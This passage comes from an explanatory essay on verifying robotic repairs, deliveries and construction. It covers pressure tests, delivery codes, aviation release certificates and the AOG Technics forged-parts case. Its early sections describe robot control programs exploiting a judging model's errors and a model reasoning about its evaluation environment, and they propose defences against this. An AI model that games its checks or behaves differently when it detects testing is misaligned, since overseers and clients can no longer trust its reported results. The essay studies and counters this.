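The most direct response is to put a sensor where the robot can't touch it, block its view, send it commands or decide when it records. A second camera at the side would have exposed the simulated hand. *QT-Opt* (2018), a project that trained robots to pick up objects, got a similar result with one camera. After each attempt, the arm moved out of view and the camera photographed the bin. The robot then tried to drop the object into the bin, and the camera photographed the bin again. If the two pictures were the same, the robot had been holding nothing.

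Of the 28 failures this check recorded for the best model, 3 were actually successful grasps. The check also relied on the robot to move its own arm away. A fixed gas detector beside the pump avoids that problem if the measurement starts after the robot has left, with the pump at its working pressure.

It also helps to choose some measurements after the work is finished. Suppose the contract lists ten acceptable ways to check the seal, and a particular bad repair would pass seven of them. If the client draws three at random after the robot reports completion, the chance that the repair passes all three is

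$$\frac{7}{10} \times \frac{6}{9} \times \frac{5}{8} \approx 0.29$$

so the client has a 71 percent chance of catching it. If the same three checks applied to every job, training could gradually favour repairs that pass those three. Random selection doesn't prevent this indefinitely, because a large fleet would eventually encounter all ten. And the ten checks must all test the agreed acceptance conditions, or the client could reject good work by inventing a new requirement.

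Unannounced inspection extends the same idea to whole jobs, at the rates worked out earlier for deterring an operator. However, a robot's sensors may reveal the inspection to its control program, for example by detecting an inspector beside the pump or an extra beacon. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, so a client shouldn't assume that an advanced planning model will ignore such signs. The inspector should therefore arrive only after the robot has left.

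Functional tests make results harder to fake. A photograph of a dry shaft shows one moment from one angle, whereas a test at full pressure can show whether the seal holds for an hour. The robot or its operator could still pass with a temporary fix, so the length of the test should depend on how such seals fail. An overly demanding test could wear out the seal or risk a spill. For a costly repair, the client could hold back part of the payment and measure again after a few weeks of normal operation.

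The model that does the work should also be separate from the model that judges it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour and found that checks become less credible as they require fewer resources and become more readily available. Signals from the working model itself require the fewest resources, but they describe the model and relate only indirectly to the actual result.

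Separation alone isn't enough, though. Robometer was a separate model that didn't change during training, and the control program still learned to exploit its errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes the same risk that false positives will draw a robot towards states the judge wrongly scores as successful. The client should therefore keep the model it uses for acceptance out of the robot's training. A different model may not help if it shares the same weakness, as Robometer and RoboReward-8B did with the drawers. An instrument that measures something else, such as gas concentration, is more likely to fail for different reasons.

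Acceptance decisions can become training data. An operator with 1,000 robots soon learns which repairs clients reject, and it has good reason to use that information to improve its robots' work. The client can't reasonably refuse to explain a rejection, but it can report the physical defect ("the seal leaks 40 parts per million at full pressure") and withhold the judging model's scores, so that the easiest way to improve the results is to fix the leak.

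### Error and fraud are probably more common

These safeguards address a problem that may be rare. Most false reports will probably come from a miscalibrated detector, a robot at the wrong pump or an operator who wants to be paid. False readings were common in the Gujarat audits, which involved no AI. Nobody appears to have published a count of commercial repair jobs in which a robot's training led it to produce misleading evidence, and the clearest examples come from simulations and laboratories.

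The objection is a good reason not to spend much on methods that address only tampering by the worker. Probing a model's internal state, for example, would be hard to justify for a $1,000 repair. But an independent measurement is useful whatever went wrong. If a fixed detector finds gas after the robot has left, the client can reject the repair without knowing whether the robot made a mistake, the operator lied or the training rewarded the wrong thing.

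| Response | Error | Operator fraud | Evidence shaped by the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor outside the worker's reach | Helps, if somebody calibrates it | Helps only if the operator can't reach it either | Helps |
| Measurement chosen after the work | Helps a little, by varying the checks | Helps | Helps, until training has adapted to the whole list |
| Unannounced inspection | Helps on the jobs inspected | Helps | Helps if the robot can't detect it |
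| Functional test | Helps | Helps if somebody else runs the test | Helps, apart from temporary fixes |
| Separate judging model | Helps if its errors differ from the worker's | Helps only if the operator doesn't control it | Helps if it stays out of training |

The right response still depends on the cause. An error may require recalibration, and fraud may justify a penalty. If training is responsible, the operator has to change the software on every robot that shares it, and the client has to reconsider its own checks. Ordinary errors don't adapt to a check, so a detector that misses 10 percent of bad seals this year will probably miss about 10 percent next year. But training on a check's results can make that check less reliable. On the real arm in the drawer experiment, the share of failures that Robometer was likely to mistake for success rose from 9.3 to 29.3 percent, although Robometer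 hadn't changed. After an operator retrains its robots, the client should therefore measure the check's error rate again, using an instrument whose results weren't used in the training.

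## Verifying deliveries

A parcel delivery is easier to verify than a pump repair because it rarely involves tolerances in millimetres. But the recipient soon removes the evidence by taking the parcel indoors, and may gain by lying about the delivery. A customer who falsely reports a missing meal gets a refund and keeps the food, whereas a pump owner who rejects a sound seal still has to arrange another repair.

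### Five conditions in "delivered"

The word "delivered" covers at least five acceptance conditions, and no single sensor can decide them all.

| Condition | What can decide it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | A scan of the label at pickup; the recipient, on opening the box | The label may be on the wrong box |
| Right place | The worker's position, compared with the agreed spot; a photograph | Satellite positioning often can't tell the third floor from the fourth |
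| Right time | The clock on the platform's server | A report can arrive before the parcel does |
| Undamaged | The recipient; a shock or temperature logger in the box | Damage may have happened after the handover |
| Received by, or left for, the right person | A code that only the recipient has; a locked compartment; a locker | Somebody else may have got hold of the code |

Scanning an order at pickup takes little effort and gives evidence that the driver has the right item. DoorDash's *Merchant to Dasher Pickup Verification* describes a unique QR code on the order receipt, which the driver scans at the restaurant. If the scan fails, the driver can type in the order number. Trexity's *What are PIN deliveries and what steps are required to complete them* describes drivers scanning packages again at the customer's address, where the app shows green for the right package and red for a wrong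 one. Both scans identify only the label, so only the recipient or whoever packed the box can confirm what is inside.

The definition of damage depends on the machine. Amazon's delivery drone hovers about 13 feet above the ground, checks that the area is clear and drops a cushioned box. Ignoring air resistance, the box lands at about 9 metres per second, or 20 miles per hour. A shock logger would register a heavy impact on every successful delivery, so any impact limit has to be based on tests of how much the cushioning can absorb.

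The order should specify whether the parcel must be "received by" the customer or "left for" them. If the customer agreed to have it left in the driveway, the delivery is complete once the parcel is there. The contract then has to specify who bears the loss if somebody steals it afterward.

### A doorstep photograph in Austin

Around the turn of 2026, Byrne Hobart, a tech writer in Austin, Texas, posted on X that a DoorDash driver had accepted his order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of the food at his front door (ARY News, *DoorDash confirms driver used AI image to fake delivery*, 2026). Hobart admitted that his story would be easy to fake, but another Austin customer replied that the same thing had happened to him, with a driver who had the same display name. DoorDash told TechCrunch that it had investigated, permanently removed the driver's account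 and compensated the customer.

Accounts differ on how closely the picture resembled the real entrance. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* reported that it roughly matched the door's leaded glass, the porch tiles and the doormat, but *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) reported that the real door looked nothing like it.

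Nobody has established how the driver did it, either. Hobart, the customer, guessed that the driver used a hacked account on a jailbroken phone (one without the manufacturer's usual software restrictions) and copied the door from photographs of earlier deliveries that DoorDash shows to drivers. DoorDash's statement didn't address this guess. SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries* notes that DoorDash requires a live picture at drop-off, and mentions an unproven suspicion that the driver also faked the location data.

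If Hobart is right about the earlier photographs, every honest delivery picture gives the next forger something to copy and shows strangers the household's doorstep. A timing check would have exposed the forgery without anyone judging the image. If a restaurant is 3 kilometres away and the driver reports the delivery one minute after accepting it, the food would have had to average 180 kilometres per hour. A missing pickup scan would have been equally suspicious.

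### A refund photograph in Dubai

In October 2026 a Dubai café, Taho Avenue, made the reverse allegation, that a customer had submitted an AI-generated photograph of spilled drinks to claim a refund. Husain's *Dubai Café Exposes AI-Generated Photo Used in Fraudulent Food Delivery Refund Claim* reports that the café said the customer had ordered boba but the picture appeared to show sago, that the writing on the cup sleeves was wrong, and that the café tapes its cups shut. It later deleted its post and said that Talabat, the delivery platform, was working to resolve the matter. Nobody independent had confirmed the allegation when Husain wrote, and her article doesn't include the customer's account.

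The café could compare the picture only with its standard packaging. A photograph of that particular bag, intact at the customer's door, would have been more useful, but it would normally come from the driver, who also has an interest in the outcome.

The café also complained that refund deductions, on top of commissions and charges of 32 to 45 percent, left it with almost nothing. A platform that can charge a disputed refund to the restaurant by default has little financial reason to examine the photograph.

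### What robots, drones and drivers record

Sidewalk robots carry food in a locked compartment. Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, states that only the delivery app or a security code entered on the robot's touch screen can unlock the compartment. The lid of a Starship Technologies robot opens only for the customer's app or the company that supplied the goods. An opened lid is good evidence that somebody with the right phone or code reached the robot, but showing that they took the parcel would require another check, such as a weight sensor in the compartment.

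The robot's recordings may not be available when a customer complains. Starship's robots have twelve cameras, but they generally discard high-resolution images very quickly. This protects passers-by but doesn't help a customer who reports a problem the next morning. If the order came through another company's app, Starship receives no customer or order details and refers the complaint to that company. The retailer's contract should therefore require the robot to save a clip of each lid opening, filed under a job number that both companies use.

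Drones usually leave the package on the ground. Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge* (2026) reports that Amazon's drone comes down closest to the customer, Wing's stays higher and lowers the package on a tether, and Zipline's stays well above the trees while it lowers a smaller "droid". Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* gives its hovering height as about 25 feet. An older Wing page says the tether releases the package once it is on the ground, but also if somebody pulls on the tether. A log entry of "package released" could refer to either event, so the verifier also needs the length of tether let out and the load on it. Amazon's flight monitors couldn't tell whether a package had reached the ground, because they see a map and no live video.

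Serve Robotics reports that it completes 99.8 percent of its deliveries. A customer can still dispute a delivery that the company counts as complete, so this figure doesn't measure losses or disputes. A retailer choosing between operators should ask each one for its number of disputes and refunds per thousand deliveries.

| Evidence | Mostly used by | Who controls it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
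| Photograph | Drivers | The driver's phone | The picture may be old, staged or generated |
| Location | Drivers, robots and drones | The phone or the machine | A hacked phone can report a false position |
| One-time code | Drivers and some robots | The platform and the recipient | The recipient may give it before getting the parcel |
| Compartment sensor | Robots | The robot's operator | An open lid doesn't show that anyone took the parcel |
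| Locker sensor | Drivers | The locker company | It can't identify what is in the box |
| Signature | Drivers | The driver's phone | Anyone can draw one |

Authenticated location and cameras that sign their images would strengthen location and photo evidence if the driver couldn't bypass the hardware. A customer's signature is weaker evidence than it looks, because a dishonest driver could forge it when it is collected on the driver's phone. Ridesharing Driver, a blog for drivers, reports that DoorDash collects signatures this way, typically from customers who have reported missing items or deliveries.

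### Recipient codes and lockers

For some high-value orders, Amazon gives the recipient a six-digit code. Amazon Flex's *Making secure deliveries with one-time password updates* (2025) tells drivers to ask for it at the door and never to accept it by phone or message. Drivers have three attempts to enter the code, and without the right one the parcel goes back to the delivery station. Three random guesses have about a 3 in a million chance of including the right code, compared with 3 in 10,000 for a four-digit code. According to Wolt's *Security code for higher value orders*, the Wolt app won't mark an order as delivered until the courier enters the correct code.

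Other companies' codes are easier to get around. Trexity's is typically the last four digits of the customer's phone number, which many people know. Uber texts the code to the customer but also includes it in the data it sends to the merchant's system. At DoorDash, a driver who can't collect the code calls and messages the customer, then shares a photograph. A dishonest driver could claim that nobody answered and submit the photograph, which is weaker evidence than the code.

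ChannelX's *Amazon Secure Delivery (One-Time Password)* (2022) describes the code as a way to combat claims that valuable items never arrived. It can also count against an honest customer. In Which?'s *Amazon one-time passwords*, a man named Michael recalls reading his code to a courier, who told him it was wrong and drove off with his laptop. Amazon refused a refund because he had given the courier the code, and he recovered the money through his bank. Another customer gave her code, opened the parcel and found printer paper instead of a laptop. (Amazon offered her a refund or a replacement.)

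A correct code proves only that the courier learned it. The recipient should therefore take the parcel and check it for tampering before reading out the code. A robot with a locked compartment removes part of this problem, because entering the code opens the lid.

A locker can provide separate evidence if its own sensors detect the door closing and weigh the parcel. The weight wouldn't necessarily reveal a swap, since a 500-sheet pack of ordinary printer paper weighs about 2.5 kilograms, similar to a boxed laptop. Lockers don't always work with delivery codes. OOHPod's *Do you accept Amazon OTP parcels?* explains that its lockers can't take parcels that need an Amazon code. Instead, the customer gives the code to OOHPod's staff, who accept the parcel at one of its shops and put it in a locker. Amazon's record then covers only the handover to the staff, so the customer depends on OOHPod's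 records for the rest.

### Two checks from one phone

Suppose a dishonest driver succeeds in forging a photograph in 1 percent of attempts, and a location also in 1 percent. If the two forgeries are independent, both succeed with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01 percent. But if one compromised phone produces both, a driver who can forge one can forge the other, and the probability is 1 percent, which is 100 times as high.

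A recipient's code comes from a different phone. If the driver wrongly obtains the code in 1 percent of attempts, for reasons unrelated to the compromised phone, the chance of forging all three drops back to 0.01 percent. The platform's server has to check the code, because a hacked app could report a match without having the code. If the driver can always submit a photograph instead, the chance returns to 1 percent. A locker's sensor helps as much as a code if the locker reports directly to the platform, but not if it only logs an "open" command from the driver's phone.

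Separate phones also don't help when the same people control them. *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) describes a group of five who created both customer and driver accounts in 2020 and 2021 and used insider access to make DoorDash pay over $2.5 million for deliveries that never happened. A delivery code would have passed from one conspirator to another. According to Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025), one of them used an employee's credential to change orders from "delivered" back to "in process", reassigned them and collected again. Paying only once per order, with no single employee able to override the limit, would have made these repeat payments much harder.

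### Low-value parcels

Requiring a delivery code costs money when nobody is there to give it. Suppose codes cause 5 percent of deliveries to fail and each second trip costs $8. That adds an average of 40 cents a parcel. If codes prevent a total loss on 4 parcels in 1,000, they save money on parcels worth more than $100. Some sellers already divide their parcels by value. Linnworks' *Secure Delivery with Amazon Shipping* explains that the code requirement applies once the insured value reaches a threshold.

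Below the threshold, a reasonable procedure would be:

1. The worker scans the label at pickup, and the platform's server records the time.
2. At the destination, the worker sends its position and a photograph. Software checks that the journey was physically possible and that the picture doesn't reuse an earlier one.
3. The platform notifies the recipient, who has 24 hours to object. If nobody objects, it pays the operator.
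4. If the scan, position or photograph is missing, that condition counts as "not shown". Silence then isn't enough, and the platform pays only if the recipient confirms the delivery or the operator finds other evidence.
5. If the recipient reports a problem, the platform refunds or replaces the order without a long investigation, and records the report against the recipient's account, the address and the worker. If nobody can tell who was at fault, the platform bears the cost.

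Spending half an hour investigating a report costs more than most dinners, so the platform has to rely mostly on the records in step 5. If 1 percent of honest customers' orders go wrong at random, a customer with 50 orders has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of five or more problems. A platform with a million such customers would therefore have almost 150 honest ones with that record. Problems also cluster at some addresses, because thieves return to the same lobby. Repeated reports are a good reason to require a code at the next delivery, but they are weak evidence of fraud.

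### High-value parcels

1. The sender records the item's serial number, weighs the parcel and seals it in a numbered tamper-evident bag. Gadgets 360 reported that Amazon India combined such bags with codes for expensive orders.
2. The platform sends a random code to the recipient only.
3. The recipient checks the bag's number and seal, and then gives the code. If a robot delivers the parcel, the code opens the compartment and a sensor records the change in weight. If the parcel goes into a locker, the locker records the deposit, and the recipient's code opens the door.
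4. Without the code, the parcel goes back to the depot. A photograph is no substitute.
5. If the code record or the seal number is missing, the condition counts as "not shown". The operator doesn't get paid and has to trace the parcel.

If the recipient denies receiving the parcel, the operator should immediately preserve the route, the code record and any video, and the recipient should keep the packaging. The retailer should refund the recipient by a fixed date and settle with the operator separately. As Which? points out, the customer's contract is with the retailer, and a customer has no way to investigate a courier.

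An adjudicator whom both the retailer and the operator accept can then examine the records. A correct code should count in the operator's favour but not decide the case. If the van left ten seconds after the code was entered, the recipient hardly had time to check the seal, and if the parcel weighed 2.1 kilograms at packing and 2.5 at the locker, it was probably not the same parcel. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the operator should bear the loss, because it chose the equipment at the door and can spread the cost over thousands of deliveries. Some recipients will exploit this rule, so the operator should be allowed to deliver their next expensive order only to a staffed counter, where they open the box in front of a witness.

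## Verifying repairs

Someone who receives the wrong parcel usually finds out by opening it, but the owner of a repaired pump can't look inside without undoing the repair. A badly fitted seal may hold for weeks before the pump leaks again. Even a seal that the robot fits perfectly won't solve the problem if a bent shaft wore out the old one, because the shaft will wear out the new one too.

The client may not have needed the repair. An operator that earns a fee per repair has a reason to report faults that don't exist, and a pump that was sound all along will pass every test afterwards. The client therefore needs evidence of the pump's condition from before the job as well as after it.

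| Evidence, in order | For the pump seal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis before the repair | The leak rate, measured the same way as it will be afterwards, and the likely cause | A second fault that the leak was hiding |
| Identity of the part | The new seal's serial or batch number and its certificate | Whether the robot fitted that seal |
| Process record | Pictures of the clean seal faces, the shaft's alignment, the tightening torques | Damage too small for the camera |
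| Functional test | A pressure test, then a run at working pressure | Faults that take weeks to appear |
| Monitoring in service | Leak, vibration and temperature readings while the pump works | Who caused a fault that appears later |

Some of this evidence is available only briefly. Nobody can measure the old leak once the robot removes the old seal, or photograph the new seal's faces once the robot closes the casing. The contract should require the robot to wait before each of those steps until the client's software confirms that the readings or photos have arrived and are usable. The client should also keep the old seal, because uneven wear on its faces suggests a bent or misaligned shaft.

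Industrial robots can supply the first and last kinds of evidence more easily than the middle ones. An inspection robot like ANYmal X could pass the same pump every day before and after the repair. If the client or another company runs the robot, its readings are also independent of the repairer. Repair robots mostly do narrow jobs. For example, gas utilities, including Con Edison in New York, have used a robot called CISBOT to seal leaking joints in cast-iron mains from the inside. The joint stays buried under the street, so the utility depends on evidence like the robot's video and gas surveys at ground level.

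### A pressure test on the new seal

In a pressure-decay test, the robot closes the valves on either side of the pump, fills the casing with air or nitrogen, and records how fast the pressure falls. The leak rate is

$$Q = \frac{V\,\Delta p}{\Delta t}$$

where $V$ is the volume of trapped gas, $\Delta p$ the fall in pressure and $\Delta t$ the time. If 2 litres (0.002 m³) lose 50 pascals in 60 seconds, the leak rate is about 0.0017 Pa·m³/s, or roughly one cubic centimetre of air a minute at atmospheric pressure. Suppose the contract allows 0.003.

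The formula assumes that the gas stays at the same temperature. At an absolute pressure of 200 kPa and a temperature of 293 K (20 °C), cooling by just 0.1 K lowers the pressure by

$$200{,}000 \times \frac{0.1}{293} \approx 68 \text{ Pa}$$

which is more than the whole drop in the test. The verifier can correct for this if it has the gas temperatures at the start and end, $T_1$ and $T_2$, along with the pressures $p_1$ and $p_2$:

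$$Q = \frac{V}{\Delta t}\left(p_1 - p_2\,\frac{T_1}{T_2}\right)$$

The same 50 Pa drop can then mean three quite different things.

| Gas temperature during the test | Pressure loss after correction | Leak rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by 0.1 K | −18 Pa | None measurable | Pass |
| Stayed the same | 50 Pa | 0.0017 Pa·m³/s | Pass |
| Rose by 0.1 K | 118 Pa | 0.0039 Pa·m³/s | Fail |

Compressing a gas heats it, and its pressure falls as it cools, so a test that begins right after filling tends to show a leak that isn't there. The operator will want to wait until the gas temperature has settled. But an operator with a leaking seal would benefit from testing while the morning sun warms the casing, because the warming raises the pressure and can hide the leak. Nobody could detect this without the temperature data.

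The test also needs an accurate thermometer. A standard uncertainty of 0.05 K in the temperature change alone adds about 0.0011 Pa·m³/s of uncertainty to a one-minute test. With a guard band for 95 percent confidence, a measured leak rate of 0.0017 Pa·m³/s then doesn't establish that the true rate is below 0.003 Pa·m³/s. A ten-minute test is much better because the same leak lowers the pressure by about 500 Pa, while the uncertainty from the thermometer stays at 34 Pa.

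A wrong volume or valve position can also cause a false pass. If the casing and pipes hold 3 litres and the operator enters 2, the calculated leak is a third too small. If the valve between the gauge and the pump is closed, the gauge measures only a short piece of sealed pipe, which will hold its pressure even if the casing leaks. The client can catch both errors by having the robot open a calibrated leak, a fitting that lets gas out at a known rate, at the far end of the casing. With 2 litres entered, a calibrated leak of 0.005 Pa·m³/s should lower the pressure by an extra 150 Pa a minute, and a different result means something is wrong with the test.

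A good result applies only to cold gas and a stationary shaft, so the pump still has to run at working temperature and pressure.

### What an aircraft mechanic signs

Airline passengers have the same problem as the pump's owner, since they can't inspect an engine and a bad repair may hold for many flights. Aviation regulators deal with this by specifying who may vouch for the work and exactly what that person vouches for.

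The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance* requires authorised certifying staff to issue a "certificate of release to service" before an aircraft flies again after maintenance. They sign on behalf of the maintenance organisation once it has verified that it carried out all the ordered work properly and that no known non-compliances endanger flight safety. For releases under the UK's Air Navigation Order, *Airworthiness of Aircraft* restricts signing to licensed engineers and people the regulator has approved or authorised.

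The signature covers only the work agreed in the order or contract. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* explains that the signature doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft is airworthy. Whoever manages the aircraft's continuing airworthiness remains responsible for that. Similarly, in the US, a mechanic's signature approves the return to service "only for the work performed" (eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). A release for the pump would cover only the seal replacement, and the client would still have to decide whether the whole pump is fit to run.

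The standard wording includes "except as otherwise specified", so the signer can state what the mechanic left undone. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC 145.A.50(b) Certification of maintenance* also calls for the signer's identity, the organisation's approval number and, where a summary replaces the details of a large job, a unique reference to the full work package. The package should retain any measured dimensions. Sometimes the maintenance instructions require a flight to complete the work. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 145.A.50(e) Certification of maintenance* treats this as incomplete maintenance, for which the organisation can issue a limited release. A client could do the same with the pump by accepting it provisionally after the pressure test and finally after the run at working temperature.

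These rules assume a human signatory. For a robot's repair, a named employee of the operator would have to sign, and that person should have read the job's records, not just the robot's summary. Signing wouldn't excuse everyone else. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has stated in a legal interpretation that others who contributed to bad maintenance may be held responsible in addition to the mechanic who approved it.

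Certain work on US airliners must also be inspected by a second person. eCFR's *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires airlines to list the items whose failure could endanger the aircraft, and bars anyone who worked on such an item from doing its required inspection. Only the inspection unit's own supervisors, or the manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, can overrule an inspector. An equivalent rule for repair robots would prevent the operator's sales or scheduling staff from changing a "fail" to a "pass".

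The same rules contain a precaution for two-engine aircraft on long routes far from an airport, and plants with a standby pump could copy it. If a mistake could disable an important system, the airline must not work on matching systems, such as those on both engines, during one maintenance visit. Where it can't avoid this, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must supervise directly. The airline must then test the systems on the ground, and in flight if its programme requires it. A robot that fits a seal incorrectly on the main pump will probably make the same mistake on the standby pump, leaving the plant without a working pump. A second robot with the same software shouldn't count as a different technician, because it would probably make that mistake too. The client should have the first pump tested and running before any robot works on the second.

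### How a part's certificate travels

A new part comes with an authorised release certificate. According to Picken (2026) in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, an approved inspector at the manufacturer checks the part, completes the certificate and sends it with the part. The certificate names the manufacturer, the regulator and the inspector, describes the part, and has a unique tracking number. The manufacturer keeps a copy, so a later owner can ask whether the certificate is genuine. After an overhaul, an approved repairer issues a new certificate, which can list the manuals used, the repairs made and the part's remaining permitted life (UK Civil Aviation Authority, *Appendix II -Authorised Release Certificate CAA Form 1*).

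An aircraft part's certificate doesn't cover its installation. According to the *Authorised Release Certificate* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the installer has to certify the installation separately before the aircraft flies. The pump seal needs the same two statements, one from its maker and one from whoever fitted it.

The UK rules make a narrow exception when an aircraft is stuck away from its main base and no part with the appropriate certificate is available. The aircraft may then use a part with another suitable certificate for at most 30 flight hours, or until it returns to its main base if that is sooner. A client with an urgent leak could similarly run the pump with the new seal for a fixed number of hours while somebody checks the seal's papers.

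### AOG Technics

AOG Technics was a British broker of aircraft parts, mostly for the CFM56, the engine in many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. Between January 2019 and July 2023 it sold 60,234 parts with forged release certificates to 50 customers for about £6.9 million, roughly 90 percent of its revenue. Many were small items like bolts, washers and seals.

An employee of the Portuguese airline TAP emailed AOG's director, Jose Zamora, copies of about 140 genuine certificates, and he altered the details. From April 2020 he made his own with the help of a graphic designer. He also forged shipping documents to suggest that AOG had bought directly from Safran, the French firm that makes the CFM56 with GE. AOG employed only Zamora, his then wife, her brother and the family nanny, but customers got emails from a "Quality Director" named David Stevens, who seems not to have existed.

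TAP's own maintenance division started buying from AOG in April 2022. In June 2023, while discussing the correct configuration of a damper with the engine's manufacturer, TAP mentioned that it also had some dampers from AOG. It sent the certificate's details, and the manufacturer replied that the supposed signatory was not an employee. Picken, the sentencing judge, says the dampers arrived in new condition. Insurance Journal reports instead that TAP's engineers became suspicious because a supposedly new part showed signs of wear. In both accounts, the forgery came to light because someone asked the purported issuer, more than a year after TAP's first purchase.

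"David Stevens" then told TAP that it must return the parts for inspection. TAP kept them in quarantine, and within two weeks Safran had confirmed that the other certificates were forged as well. Regulators published warnings on 4 August. EASA's *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics* noted that AOG had not disclosed where the parts or the certificates came from. In September, a High Court order compelled AOG to give the engine makers a list of its sales, with the buyers and the true sources of the parts.

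Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from being a company director for eight years. The court left compensation and confiscation for later.

Zamora said he had believed the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety problem with any of them. Picken answered that without genuine documents, nobody can confirm whether the parts met the requirements for a certificate. The affected aircraft therefore stayed on the ground until mechanics had replaced the parts, although no one had shown that any bolt was defective. An inspector can measure a bolt's diameter but can't recover its heat-treatment history.

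A digital signature on each certificate would have stopped Zamora from altering the PDFs unnoticed, but not from attaching a genuine certificate to a different part or using one certificate for several sales, which he also did. Bolts often have no serial numbers, so if three customers each hold 100 bolts under the same certificate for 100, someone has to add up the quantities to notice the reuse. Fortune (2024) reported that an industry coalition including Boeing, Safran and Delta recommended more secure digital records, stricter accreditation of suppliers and better traceability.

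The cheapest protection for an ordinary pump seal is the check that exposed AOG. The client or its verifier contacts the seal's maker, using contact details that don't come from the certificate, and asks whether it issued the certificate, for which part number and for how many pieces.

### The manufacturer as witness and competitor

A modern pump's controller may record motor current, bearing temperature, running hours and fault codes. These are some of the best data for judging a repair, because they cover the time both before the robot arrived and after it left. The owner may have a legal right to the data, but reading them can still require the manufacturer's software or a visit from its technician.

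The manufacturer knows better than anyone how a healthy pump of that model behaves. It often also sells seals and repairs, so it loses business when someone else's robot does the job. It could set its software to report an "unapproved part" as a fault, or charge other repairers high prices for access. It might also blame a later breakdown on the seal when its own bearing failed.

A manufacturer with a commercial interest can still be right. Safran supplies parts for the engines it helps to make, so it had a commercial reason to discredit AOG's parts, and its statements about the certificates were correct. Only Safran could say whether a particular inspector worked there, and the client can reasonably accept a manufacturer's word on which certificates and serial numbers are genuine. But others can measure whether a seal leaks, so the client should ask for the raw logs and compare them with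 readings from an instrument that the manufacturer doesn't control.

### Paying for faults that appear later

No test on the day can reveal a fault that takes weeks to develop, so part of the payment should depend on how the pump performs afterwards. How long to wait depends on how quickly bad repairs fail. Suppose that one seal replacement in ten is bad, that bad seals last 500 running hours on average and fail at a constant rate, and that good ones last for years. The share of bad seals that have started to leak after $t$ hours is

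$$1 - e^{-t/500}$$

or 63 percent after 500 hours and 95 percent after 1,500. If the pump is still dry after 1,500 hours, about nine weeks of continuous running, the chance that it has a bad seal has fallen from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. The contract has to count running hours and not weeks, because a standby pump that nobody switches on will stay dry however badly the robot fitted the seal. Aviation does this too, and expresses limits on a part's life in flying hours or landings where those matter more than the date.

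Suppose the client pays $1,000 for the repair, and redoing it would cost the operator $800. If the client holds back only $200 until the 1,500 hours are over, an operator told of a leak saves $600 by giving up the $200 instead of redoing the repair. The client should hold back about $800 or get a warranty it can enforce. But a small operator may struggle to wait nine weeks for most of its money, and the client would gain by falsely reporting a leak in the eighth week. It is therefore better for a neutral party to hold the money and for its release to depend on a detector that neither side controls.

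Withholding payment doesn't cover the damage a failed repair does to everything around it. The known losses from AOG's parts were £39.3 million, about nine times what AOG charged for the parts those figures cover, though the defence pointed out that some losses might have been counted twice. American Airlines lost the most, though it had never bought from AOG directly. It found unapproved parts in 28 engines and spent $15.9 million just on leasing replacements. AOG's entire revenue over the four and a half years would have covered about a fifth of the losses, so a warranty from AOG would have been of limited use. For a pump whose failure could stop a plant, the client should ask for proof of the operator's insurance as well as a warranty.

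One leak in week six may be bad luck. US airlines on long two-engine routes also have to track the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the fleet. For routes that stay within two hours of an airport, the airline must look for common causes and systemic errors if the rate averages more than 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours over a year. A client with four pumps can't calculate a meaningful rate, but the operator or its insurer can. The client could ask for the number of repeat repairs per hundred jobs for each version of the robot's software.

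The two sides may also disagree about why a seal failed. Running a pump without liquid can ruin a good seal in minutes, and the operator will suspect the client of doing this. The monitoring should therefore cover how the client used the pump, most obviously through suction pressure and motor current, as well as whether it leaked. If the client's own log has a gap just before the leak began, the operator has a fair case for refusing to pay. The failed seal may settle the argument, because running dry leaves heat marks and grit leaves scratches. The client should keep the seal, as TAP did with the dampers, until an expert both sides accept has examined it.

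## Verifying construction against the specification

A client can have a repaired pump taken apart for inspection, but can't check the inside of a concrete wall without breaking it. Builders therefore check work in stages, while it is still visible, and a robot that builds walls will have to allow for those checks.

Verification starts with drawings and a specification, which set each part's position, material and tolerances. From these the contractor writes an inspection and test plan, which lists the checks at each stage, who makes them and what records each check produces. The American Concrete Institute's *ACI 311.4R-05*, a guide to inspecting concrete, advises tailoring the plan to each project, because complexity, building codes and the desired quality vary.

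Some of these checks are hold points. Aconex's *Hold Point / Witness Point*, a help page for construction software, defines a hold point as a mandatory check where work must stop until a designated authority, such as an engineer or third-party inspector, approves going further. *Hold Points*, from Missouri's transport department (MoDOT), includes an inspection of the forms (the moulds for wet concrete), dimensions and reinforcement before a pour.

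US building codes also require special inspections of work in which a hidden fault could endanger people, such as structural welds. The owner, not the contractor, hires the inspector. The National Research Council's *Inspection and Other Strategies for Assuring Quality in Government Construction* (1991) describes similar "controlled inspections", which the specifications list so that contractors know about them before signing the contract. At the end of the project, the contractor hands over as-built records, which show what it built, including any departures from the drawings.

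| Work | What to check while it is visible | What hides it | What somebody can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Bar size, spacing, connections | Concrete | Locate bars by radar; break out concrete to examine a connection |
| Welds | Preparation of the edges, each layer of weld | More weld, then paint or fireproofing | Strip the coating and test with ultrasound |
| Waterproofing | Thickness, overlaps, punctures | Soil or tiles | Dig it up, or wait for a leak |

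### The Hung Hom inquiry

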